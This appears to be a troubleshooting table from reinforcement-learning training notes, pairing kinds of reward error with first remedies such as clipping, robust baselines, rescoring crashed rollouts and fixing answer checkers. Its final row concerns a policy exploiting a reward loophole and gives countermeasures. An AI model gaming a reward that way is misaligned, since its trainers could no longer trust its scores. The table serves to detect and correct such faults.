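| Kind of reward error | First thing to try |
|---|---|
| Reward outside its proper range | Clip it before computing any baseline |
| Rare huge reward with no proper range | Robust centre with a bounded map, with c and κ set from many groups |
| Isolated errors in graded rewards, within range | Leave-one-out Huber or Hodges–Lehmann centre, with no group divisor |
| Scorer crash or failed call recorded as 0 | Score again, or remove the rollout before computing the baseline |
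| Small scoring noise among nearly equal answers | Fixed constant as the divisor, or a minimum on the standard deviation |
| Random pass/fail flips | Keep the leave-one-out mean and train longer |
| Correct answers rejected for their format | Fix the answer checker, then recheck failures on easy prompts |
| False passes on hard prompts | Check lone passes with a stronger verifier |
| Wrong answer key | Correct the key or drop the prompt |
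| Small reward term dominating all-fail groups | Remove the group divisor, or drop groups with no correct answer |
| Loophole that the policy exploits | Close it and restart from an earlier checkpoint; if it cannot be closed, audit passes and score caught hacks below ordinary failures |
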